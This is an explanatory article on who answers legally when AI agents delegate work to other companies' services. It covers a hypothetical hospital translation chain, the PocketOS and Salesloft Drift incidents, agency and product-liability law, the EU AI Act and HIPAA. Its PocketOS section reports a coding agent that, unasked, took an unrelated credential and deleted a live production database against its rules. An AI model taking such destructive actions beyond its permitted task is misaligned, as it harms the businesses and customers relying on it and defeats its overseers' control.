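# Who answers when AI agents delegate work to other AI services

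## What happens when an AI agent hands work to another service, and why is blame hard to place?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as calling other services, to complete a task. Agents often pass parts of a task, along with the data those parts need, to models and tools that other companies run. Those companies may rely on further companies. A delegation chain is the sequence of parties through which a task or its data passes, from the person who asked to the service that acts last. Each handover from one organisation's system to another's is a hop. The deployer is the organisation that uses an agent for its own purposes. A downstream service is any model, tool or agent that receives work or data from the agent and is run by another organisation.

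When harm arises several handoffs away from the deployer, the injured person has usually never dealt with the company whose system failed, and sometimes the deployer has not either. Subcontracting has long led to disputes, but AI agents speed it up and, in some designs, software picks the subcontractor.

### How a task moves down the chain

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes how a group of agents might produce a financial report. An orchestrator agent divides up the work and has an agent with a search tool find market news and company filings. A document-reading agent extracts revenue and net income from the filings. An agent that can run code then looks for trends in the figures, and the orchestrator combines the pieces into a summary. None of these agents could have written the report alone. The process is the same whether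 one company owns all four agents or four companies own one each, but ownership matters a great deal in deciding who answers for the result.

A hop is a request and a reply. The sending system transmits an instruction, the data needed for the job and usually a credential, a string of characters that proves the sender has permission. The receiving system does the work and returns a result, but the sender does not see which other companies the receiver called on unless the receiver discloses them.

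Consider a hospital that uses vendor A's agent to prepare discharge sheets, the instructions that patients take home. For a patient who does not read English, the chain might look like this:

```
Hospital (deployer)
   |
   |  patient's record + "prepare a discharge sheet"
   v
Vendor A's discharge agent
   |
   |--- record + drafting instructions ---> Model provider B
   |<-- draft sheet in English ------------
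   |
   |--- draft sheet + target language ----> Translation service C
   |<-- translated sheet ------------------        |
   |                                               |  stored copies
   v                                               v
Patient receives the sheet                       Host D
```

A has a standing contract with B. During the task, A's agent picks C from several translation services, and C keeps its files on machines that D runs. D then leaks the stored records. Separately, C mistranslates "one tablet every twelve hours" as "one tablet every two hours", and the patient follows the sheet and is injured.

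The hop from A to B, a contracted model provider, is the most familiar kind. People at A compared providers, accepted B's terms and built the product around B's model. They cannot predict each output, but they know who produces it and on what terms.

An agent may also call a fixed tool, such as a drug database that A's engineers connected when they built the product. The tool does one narrow job, and the engineers can test it beforehand and limit what the agent may ask of it. The agent decides when to use the tool, but people have already chosen whose tool it will use.

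The agent chooses C at run time, so nobody at the hospital or at A has approved C by name, and C may handle one sheet and never appear again. Ordinary software companies work differently. Clari/Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams, uses its *Trust Center* security page to announce the name and effective date of each new subcontractor that will handle customers' data. For example, it added 1Mind from 30 May 2026. Customers who read the notice can ask questions first. The hospital has no such chance when an agent selects a translator in the middle of a task, unless A has built in a list of approved services or a pause for consent.

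In the remaining kind of handover, the work goes to another party's agent. Suppose A's agent asks an insurer's agent whether the patient's policy covers a drug. The insurer's agent follows the insurer's instructions, plans its own steps and may delegate again. It is more like a counterpart than a tool, and A cannot configure it or inspect its plan.

Shared technical standards make the last two kinds of handover cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues name the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents communicate with one another. They expect that if such standards bring the cost of connecting agents close to zero, the network of agents could grow faster than the safeguards around it. This forecast depends on how quickly businesses adopt agents. A single chain can also combine different kinds of handover. For example,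 C may have carefully vetted D and have a long-standing contract with it, while D is unknown to the hospital.

### Three questions about the same harm

After the leak and the overdose, a regulator wants someone to explain how patient records were leaked, and the patient wants compensation. An investigator working for the regulator, the patient or the hospital wants to know what happened between the hospital's request and the printed sheet.

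The regulator wants accountability, the obligation to explain and answer for an outcome. A customer or an injured person may want the same. Compensation falls under liability, a legal duty to pay for a loss or pay a penalty. The investigator needs traceability, the ability to reconstruct who delegated what to whom and what each party did.

These can point to different companies. A privacy regulator may require the hospital to explain a leak from D's machines, even though no one at the hospital knew D existed. The patient may have the strongest factual case against C but prefer to sue the hospital because it is nearby and solvent. C alone may hold the text that its system received and returned, which would help show whether A was at fault, and C has good reason to be careful with that evidence. Different laws also cover the two harms. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the GDPR, the European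 Union's data protection law, apply mainly to the leaked records, while the wrong dose falls largely under the general law of negligence and defective products.

A company can also answer for a harm it did not cause. Two recent incidents show how widely the answers to the three questions can differ. In one, an agent took a destructive action, and in the other, an intruder used access that companies had granted to a chat service.

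### The PocketOS deletion

Car rental firms use software from PocketOS, a small company, to run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The next day, founder Jer Crane published the company's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He explains that the agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it came across a credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for another credential, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to instruct Railway, the company's cloud host, to delete a storage volume holding the live data, which was gone in nine seconds.

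PocketOS had created that credential, an API token, to add and remove web domains. Crane says that neither he nor his colleagues knew it could also delete data. The next morning, a Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The permanent loss was much smaller than it first appeared. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that Railway restored the data within about half an hour once its chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with Crane. The rental firms had still lost the weekend, and Crane had already contacted lawyers.

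Crane blamed two companies, Cursor and Railway. Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but they did not stop this one. Railway had accepted the deletion with no confirmation step, stored the backups in the same volume as the data, and issued tokens with far more power than their purpose required. He left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post.

Cooper described the event to ABC News as the work of a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, which places the fault on PocketOS's side. Railway conceded more in a longer reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that the request was properly authenticated and that Railway's system treated it like any other. But he acknowledged that Railway's process for creating tokens had not made it obvious which one to pick, and that the easiest path produced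 one with too much access. He and Crane disagree on whether narrower tokens existed. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but as he describes them, these ordinary tokens differ in how much of an account they reach, not in what they permit there. Crane's complaint therefore appears to be right on one point, that none of them could be limited to managing domains.

Railway also had a safer deletion procedure that it had not applied everywhere. A customer who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion sent directly by software took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that deletions by that route were immediate and permanent, and quoted the documentation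 that warned of it. Railway therefore knew of the hazard, but its customers could also have read about it. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by software, and told customers in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that it made the change after seeing an agent delete a production database.

ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its report includes no reply from either. The report also wrongly calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor". If a national news organisation can confuse two of the four companies in the chain, a harmed customer may well do the same.

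When Crane asked, the agent produced a statement listing the rules it had broken, which was described as a confession in many headlines. Live Science pointed out that an AI system generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the current conversation, so the statement is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. The useful evidence is the request Railway received, which Crane and Abdelwahab both published.

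### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Salesloft, which makes sales software, acquired it in 2024. According to The Record, these companies typically connected Drift to their data at Salesforce, a cloud company that stores customer records for many businesses. For this connection, Drift held OAuth tokens, credentials that let one service act inside another without the user's password.

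According to Salesloft's published findings from an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept its code, between March and June 2025. The intruder then entered the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and took the tokens. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the campaign, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the intruder used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and other credentials. The intruder also used tokens for a related product, Drift Email, to access a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Because the tokens were genuine, the intruder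 did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

Although no AI agent misbehaved in the Drift case, it is relevant because hundreds of companies had granted Drift standing access, the same kind of access that agents need to work across company boundaries.

The most detailed customer account comes from the security and network company Cloudflare (2025), which used Salesforce for support tickets and had Drift on its website. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's tickets in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare's engineers reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Some of Cloudflare's own customers had pasted passwords and keys into their tickets, and the company found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. Those customers were one step further removed from Drift than Cloudflare was, and most had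 presumably never thought about it.

News of the theft travelled slowly along the same chain. Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but, as Krebs on Security (2025) noted, it did not say then that anyone had stolen tokens. Cloudflare heard from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August and notified its own affected customers on 2 September, sixteen days after the copying. The software company Elastic received no notice that it was affected and found one exposed mailbox through its own investigation. In September 2025 CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account. Salesloft's summary of the finished investigation mentions the use of GitHub access tokens but does not explain how the intruder obtained them.

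The table lists the organisations in each chain and what each had in its power.

| Incident | Organisation | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | PocketOS | The agent's project rules, the file containing the token, and whether to keep backups elsewhere |
| PocketOS | Cursor | The agent software, its standing instructions and its checks on destructive commands |
| PocketOS | Anthropic | The model that generated the agent's steps |
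| PocketOS | Railway | Token permissions, the delete function and the host's backups |
| PocketOS | Car rental firms | Nothing in the chain beyond their choice of PocketOS |
| Drift | Salesloft | Drift's code, its cloud environment, the stored tokens and the first warning to customers |
| Drift | GitHub and Amazon Web Services | The platforms on which Salesloft kept code and ran Drift |
| Drift | Salesforce | The platform holding customers' records, and the power to disconnect Drift |
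| Drift | Google | The Workspace mail service, and the power to revoke Drift Email's access |
| Drift | Cloudflare, Elastic and other customers | The decision to connect Drift, and what their records contained |
| Drift | Cloudflare's customers | What they typed into support tickets |

### The problem of many hands

Philosophers and political theorists call it a "problem of many hands" when many people's actions cause a harm, but no one of them had enough control, knowledge or fault to be blamed for all of it. Each can truthfully point to something that another did. The PocketOS deletion fits this description closely. It required a token left in a readable file, a token with excessive powers, an agent that acted without asking, and a host that deleted at once. If any one of these had been absent, the rental firms' Saturday would not have been disrupted. Tomašev and colleagues cite the problem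 as one reason it is difficult to track accountability through large groups of agents. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) uses the term "distributed causation" for the same condition, in which no single actor controls every link between a decision and its result.

People are still responsible for what an agent does. Medsker and Virmani themselves insist that behind an agent's "decision" to delete a database are a person who set the permissions, a team that designed the training and someone who authorised the deployment. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, a consultant's essay (Brinsa, 2026), distinguishes an agent's instructions from its access. PocketOS's agent broke its written rules but stayed within the access its token gave it, and that access determined how much damage it could do. Brinsa also reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission,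 the US consumer protection agency, said in September 2026 that he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". According to Ferguson, when AI companies had claimed that a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it following instructions. PocketOS is a partial counterexample, since its agent broke its rules. Brinsa cautions that Ferguson's remarks indicate how he would like to enforce the law and are not backed by any rule or court decision.

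Blame is hard to divide when many parties are involved, but a company can still accept responsibility. Cloudflare had not lost the tokens, yet it told its customers that it was responsible for the tools it chose. It could say this because it had chosen Drift. People also chose the services in the PocketOS case, where Crane's company had signed up for both Cursor and Railway. In the hospital's chain, by contrast, vendor A can say that none of its staff selected translation service C, and the hospital can say that it had never heard of C.

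## Who is liable under general law when a downstream service causes harm?

The patient who took a tablet every two hours cannot sue the agent that produced the sheet. Only a legal person (a human being, a company or another body that the law recognises) can owe a duty or pay damages. Solicitors Journal, a magazine for lawyers, explains that AI agents do not qualify, so a court must attribute the agent's acts to someone. The candidates for the wrong dose are the hospital, vendor A, model provider B and translation service C. Host D leaked records but had no part in the dose.

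Solicitors Journal found no court case directly about an AI agent that causes loss, though cases on older automation suggest that courts would look to the people behind the system. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a failure in a trading platform's systems led programs to complete trades at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether there had been a mistake, the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at the programmer's state of mind when writing the program. That works for a program that follows fixed rules, but the engineers who built A's agent had no view about C for a court to consider.

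### Agency law, from principal to subagent

Agency law governs when one person's acts have legal consequences for another. Its standard US summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which courts often follow although it does not bind them. Under section 1.01, two persons are principal and agent when both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. Paying for a service does not by itself create this relationship. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, gives the example of *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), in which a company had given $8,000 to a website. The company was not liable for a damaging message that the site's operator posted, because the sponsorship gave it no right to control what the operator published.

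An agent's authority extends beyond its literal instructions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an employer who tells an assistant to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, without saying how. The assistant books an overnight courier for $150 when others would have charged $100 or $75. The assistant's authority depends on whether they reasonably believed the employer wanted this. Similarly, the hospital asked A for a discharge sheet that the patient could read but did not say who should translate it. A could reasonably think that translation was part of the job. It is less clear that A could reasonably think the hospital would accept any translator A's software happened to find, though their contract might settle this.

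Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, a subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The agent needs actual or apparent authority to make the appointment, and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. A would therefore be responsible to the hospital for the mistranslation if C were A's subagent. C probably isn't, because a subagent must agree to act on the principal's behalf and under its control, and a translation service that sells to anyone on standard terms has not agreed to that. The hospital would have to rely on its contract with A instead.

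Vicarious liability matters more to the patient than what the companies owe one another. It makes an employer pay for a tort (a civil wrong, such as negligence) that an employee commits in the course of the job, however careful the employer was. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, an agent counts as an employee if the principal is entitled to direct the "manner and means" of the work. A business that hires an independent contractor buys a result and leaves the method to the contractor, and as a general rule it does not pay for the contractor's negligence. The hospital does not control how A's software works, and A does not control how C translates. Under that rule, neither pays for C's negligence, and the patient, who has never heard of C, has a claim only against C.

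There are exceptions, and hospitals are unusually exposed to them. A business that carelessly picks an incompetent contractor is liable for that carelessness. Some duties are also non-delegable, so a party that hands over the work remains responsible for it. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court applied this principle to school swimming lessons that a contractor ran, and gave patients as another example of people who depend on such a duty. According to the law firm Mishcon's *AI and liability* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), which issues non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, expanded on the principle in the final version of its 2026 statement on AI harms. US courts have often held hospitals liable for the mistakes of independent doctors whom patients took to be hospital staff. Similarly, a patient who receives a discharge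 sheet from a nurse has good reason to think that the hospital wrote it.

The hospital may also have been negligent itself. A 2024 rule of the US health department required providers that take federal money to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical texts. If nobody reviewed the sheet, the patient can build a case on that failure without tracing fault further down the chain.

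### Why software does not fit the agency model

DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, argues that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, because it is not a person that can hold rights and bear obligations. She regards it as an instrument of its user, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions in a way that its designer and user did not expect, the user's position under agency law is the same as with any other faulty instrument. She contrasts this with an employee's "frolic", a private errand for which the employer is not liable, because software has no errands of its own. On this view, it does not help A to say that none of its staff selected C, because A selected C using a program.

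The instrument rule also prevents the patient from holding A vicariously liable for the program's choice. If a clerk at A had picked C from a list without checking its record, A would be automatically liable once the patient proved that the clerk was careless. A program cannot be careless in the legal sense, so there is no employee's wrong for A to answer for, and the patient must prove that A breached its own duty or that its product was defective. Solicitors Journal reports the UKJT's view that vicarious liability is hard to apply directly to AI systems, although an employer may still be liable when a human employee causes harm by using AI.

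Negligent selection changes in a similar way. Since no person at A compared translators, a court would have to examine how A built the software that did. It might ask whether A limited the agent to services it had tested, or made the agent compare the doses in the two versions of the sheet. The US law firm FKKS expects courts to consider how carefully a company chose its AI vendor, tested the agent and monitored its output, and expects the standard to change quickly as industry practice matures. That leaves today's claimant in a weak position, because there is still little established practice for software that chooses suppliers by itself. The patient must also show that a better selection process would have avoided C, which is difficult if C had a good record until then.

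Srinivasan (2026), in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that when one company's agent selects another's at run time, no human has approved that combination, and this breaks the chain of authorisation that vicarious liability depends on. DeMott's view works well for A's own agent, which is A's tool, but poorly for C, which is a separate company with its own software and is not anyone's tool. If C's system had passed the sheet to another translator, A could truthfully say that neither its staff nor its software had chosen that translator.

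Desai and Riedl accept that agency law does not fit software directly. They use it as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, and they rely heavily on APIs, the interfaces through which one company's program sends requests to another's, to limit what an agent can do. The PocketOS deletion is a reason for caution about relying on APIs, because Railway's API accepted the agent's request.

### Rulings and official statements so far

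The best-known decision on a company's own AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a traveller could buy a ticket first and claim the discount afterwards. Another page on the site contradicted this, and the airline refused the refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for negligent misrepresentation.

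The hospital is in the same position as Air Canada, since it gave the patient the wrong information. But the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and nobody in the case asked whether a supplier of the chatbot should share the cost. *Moffatt* is therefore little help to the patient against A, B or C.

A German court ruled similarly in June 2026, holding Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. If other courts agree, a printed warning that software translated the sheet would give the hospital little protection, especially against a patient who cannot read the English original.

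*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, concerns a software supplier's liability. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, that all of them turned him down, and that the screening discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 the court allowed claims against Workday itself to proceed, reasoning that Workday could be the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated to it a traditional part of their job, rejecting candidates. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, filed a brief supporting this theory, according to AI Standard of Care's *Agentic AI Liability*.

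An order of May 2025 gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a collective, in which each person has to opt in. That website also describes this order, too broadly, as a nationwide class certification. Neither order decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

*Mobley* shows that a plaintiff can sometimes sue the deployer's vendor directly. The court treated Workday, a company, as the agent, so the ruling is consistent with DeMott's view that software cannot be an agent. The ruling also depends on the wording of US employment laws, which count an employer's agent as an employer. In a negligence claim, the patient could not rely on such wording and would have to show that A or C owed them a duty of care.

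California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in court that the AI autonomously caused the harm. If the hospital is in California, neither it nor A can plead that the agent chose C by itself, and B cannot plead that its model acted alone. Each can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that another party was at fault. Srinivasan objects that the statute was written with one AI system in mind and does not show how to divide a loss among several companies. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on tort law, likewise finds that California's recent AI statutes leave open how to allocate responsibility among user, developer and design.

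Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar position at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, where he objected to "anthropomorphizing" AI tools. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) reports that he compared agents to tools, saying that when a person tells a tool to do something and it does so, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also thought that AI developers might fall under the authority the FTC already uses against businesses that do not disclose data breaches. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* adds that Ferguson wants to try existing consumer protection and product liability law before asking for new powers. Within days, the news site Semafor reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

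Ferguson's test is harder to apply to a chain than to a single tool because a chain involves more than one instruction. The hospital asked for a discharge sheet, A wrote the agent's standing instructions, and the agent told C what to translate. Hennis reads the remarks as pointing to whoever gave the instruction, which inside a business is often its own staff. Ferguson's record suggests that he would be slower to pursue the maker of a general tool. Zweifel-Keegan recounts that Ferguson opposed an FTC order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because it penalised a developer for deception that other people might commit with its product, and that the agency later vacated the order under his leadership. An FTC investigation would not by itself compensate the patient for the injury.

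### Product liability for software

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. In the United States, how far it extends to software is still unsettled. FKKS expects plaintiffs to argue that an agent's design was defective because the agent lacked guardrails or did not ask for human approval before high-stakes actions. It also expects courts to ask whether a safer design was feasible. Under that theory, the patient would argue that A should have designed its agent to stop when the doses in the two versions differed. Srinivasan doubts that the rules on component parts can be applied to C, because they assume that a manufacturer decided in advance what went into the product, and A's engineers never specified C.

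The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make European law clearer by expressly treating software and AI systems as products. It counts software developers, including the providers of AI systems, as manufacturers. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was at fault. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products that reach the market from that date, so an older version of A's agent might still fall under the 1985 directive.

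The compensation covers injury, including the overdose, as well as damage to property and the loss of data that the person does not use for work. The rental firms in the PocketOS case would have no claim, because their lost bookings were business data. The patient also could not use the directive to claim for the leak itself from D's machines, since a stolen copy leaves the original record intact.

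If a defective component made the whole product defective, the component's maker is liable to the injured person, as is the manufacturer of the finished product. A component can be software or a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions. B's model plainly could be a component of A's discharge agent. C's service is a harder case, because the rule covers a component only if the manufacturer integrated or connected it, or authorised or agreed to someone else doing so. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer does not agree to a connection merely by making it technically possible.

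That qualification fits a customer who connects another firm's device to a smart-home system. It fits A less well, because A sold software that could make such connections, and that software made this one. A court that shares DeMott's view of software would probably say that A itself had connected C. Even if the court disagreed, the patient could argue that an agent that sends dosage instructions to an unvetted translator is defective regardless of what the translator does.

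C can argue in its own defence that the wrong interval on the sheet is bad information, and that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice drew that distinction under the 1985 directive in *Krone* (2021). It ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product when its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The revised directive keeps the distinction. The patient would reply that the defect is in the translation software, which is a product, and that the sheet is only evidence of it. Courts have yet to decide how the distinction applies to AI systems, whose output is very often information.

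The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. Since C may hold the key evidence, these powers could decide the case. But they apply only against a defendant, so the patient would have to sue A or the hospital first and hope that their records name C.

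### Roles under the EU AI Act

Regulators enforce the EU's AI Act, which gives injured people no right to compensation. But a company's breach of the Act's safety duties can support a claim under the revised Product Liability Directive, which lets a court presume that a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

Duties under the Act depend on a company's role. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer uses a system under its own authority. In the discharge chain, A is a provider and the hospital is a deployer. B provides a general-purpose model, which has separate rules. If C translates with AI, it is the provider of its own system. For high-risk systems, Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign human oversight to people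 with the right training and authority.

Article 25, on responsibilities along the value chain, covers companies whose role changes. A hospital would take on the provider's duties if it put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modified one, or repurposed an ordinary system for a high-risk use. Hennis points out that the Product Liability Directive has a similar rule, under which anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer.

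Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies tools, services or components for it. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Most free and open-source components are exempt. A could sign such an agreement with B, but an agent that finds C in the middle of a task has no obvious way to do so. A would therefore have to limit its agent to suppliers already under contract.

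But that obligation may never apply to the hospital's chain, because software that drafts and translates discharge sheets is probably high-risk only if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to fine model providers like B up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching their own obligations.

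### Is existing law enough?

The UKJT thinks existing law is mostly adequate for harm caused by AI, at least in England and Wales. Its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers unintended harm. According to SCL's summary, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), established rules on contract, negligence, product liability and misrepresentation can deal with such harm without a special regime for AI. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) comes to a similar conclusion about tort law, which he thinks needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul. He compares the difficulty of tracing harm to an AI system with medical malpractice, where courts routinely decide whether a patient would have recovered with better treatment.

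Courts can also infer fault without examining the software. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. The translated sheet's dose, six times as frequent as the one in the English draft, is equally strong evidence, because anyone with both documents can see that the error arose in translation.

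Existing law works tolerably well for this patient, mainly because the hospital at the top of the chain has its own duty of care. The case for reform is stronger when several systems cause the harm together. If A's agent had shortened the draft and C had then misread the shortened line, each could blame the other. Srinivasan argues that without a record of what each agent passed on, a plaintiff could hardly prove which one caused the harm, and a court would have no evidence for dividing the fault. Herbosch's comparison is weaker here because a malpractice claimant usually knows who gave the treatment and can ask for the medical file.

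Contracts do not close this gap. If A and C ever agree terms, A can have C promise to cover A's losses, but the patient is not a party to that agreement, and FKKS notes that such arrangements do not bind consumers or regulators.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, while experts warn that US law may not cover agents that go rogue and Congress is drafting bills. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the policy to cause disputes over who pays. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, supports liability as a tool but thinks it needs three changes first. In Europe, the Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier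 to prove. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation.

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that essential gaps remain in liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of AI models. Such a gap could arise in the discharge chain if A told its agent to use only approved translators and B's model ignored the instruction, much as the agent in the PocketOS case broke its project rules. B would be the company best able to correct the flaw, but it has no contract with the patient, and its contract with A may well cap what it owes. *AI liability clarified?* reports the UKJT's view that, in England, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm downstream. In the United States, the law professor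 Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers, so the patient would have to prove that B was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

B cannot have predicted this sheet or this translator, but it surely knows that its models sometimes disregard instructions and that customers use them in health care. A court that defines the foreseeable risk broadly could find B negligent under existing law, but one that defines it narrowly would leave the loss with the hospital and A. The gap in B's liability is smaller in the EU, where the component rule could make B liable without proof of fault if the patient can show that the model was defective and that the defect made A's agent unsafe.

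## How does HIPAA pass duties down a chain of contractors?

Under HIPAA, every company that handles a patient's record on the hospital's behalf has its own legal duties, including D, which the hospital has never heard of. The leak is therefore easier to deal with than the overdose, because a regulator can act against D without first deciding whether D was anyone's agent or whether A chose its translator carelessly.

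Congress passed HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, in 1996. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the detailed rules, which are in Parts 160 and 164 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and its Office for Civil Rights enforces them. The Privacy Rule limits how organisations may use and disclose protected health information, which is identifiable information about a person's health, care or payment for care. The Security Rule requires safeguards for that information in electronic form, and the Breach Notification Rule requires notice when protected health information gets out. The rules apply in full to covered entities, which are health plans, clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats, and providers, such as the hospital, that handle transactions like insurance claims electronically.

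### Who becomes a business associate

*Part 160—General Administrative Requirements*, in the government's online edition of the regulations (eCFR), defines a business associate as a person outside the hospital's workforce who "creates, receives, maintains, or transmits" protected health information on the hospital's behalf, for work such as billing or data analysis. A subcontractor is anyone outside a business associate's workforce to whom the business associate "delegates a function, activity, or service". A subcontractor that handles protected health information for a business associate is also a business associate.

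A, B, C and D therefore all qualify, as long as the sheet identifies the patient. A's agent does not qualify, because software is not a "person" under HIPAA either. When the agent sends a record to C, A has disclosed it.

HHS's *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013) explains that a company that meets the definition of a business associate is one even if the party above it never arranged the required contract. C could be in this position if A's agent found it in the middle of a task. A business associate may use protected health information only as its contract permits or the law requires. Without a contract, C therefore breaks the Privacy Rule by translating the sheet, perhaps without knowing that the rule applies to it.

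A could avoid the problem by removing everything that identifies the patient before its agent contacts C, since the rules do not apply to properly de-identified information. Even with a contract, A must make reasonable efforts to send C only the minimum necessary for the job. For example, a translator needs the dosing instructions but not the patient's insurance number.

A company that only carries information is exempt as a conduit. HHS calls this exception narrow and gives the postal service, private couriers and internet service providers as examples. A conduit may store data briefly in transit and look at it occasionally to check that it is arriving. B is not a conduit even if it deletes every record within seconds, because it needs to read the record to draft the sheet. D is not a conduit either, because HHS counts a storage company as a business associate even if it never looks at the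 data. HHS's reason is that a storage company has a lasting opportunity to see the data, rather than a carrier's passing one.

The industry was still unsure whether HIPAA covered hosts that store only encrypted files and have no key until HHS issued guidance on cloud computing in 2016. *OCR releases HIPAA guidance on cloud computing services*, a summary by the law firm Bricker Graydon, says that lacking the key does not exempt a host. The guidance also covers a cloud company that works for another contractor, as D does for C. McDonald Hopkins' *OCR addresses business associate concerns for cloud services* explains that such a company needs an agreement with the business associate above it.

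### From contract duties to direct liability

Before 2009, HHS could penalise the hospital for breaking the rules but could not penalise A. A's duties came from its contract with the hospital, and it was up to the hospital to enforce them. The HITECH Act of 2009 applied parts of the Privacy and Security Rules directly to business associates. In July 2010, HHS proposed treating subcontractors as business associates too. It adopted the change in the Omnibus Rule in January 2013, and companies had to comply by 23 September of that year.

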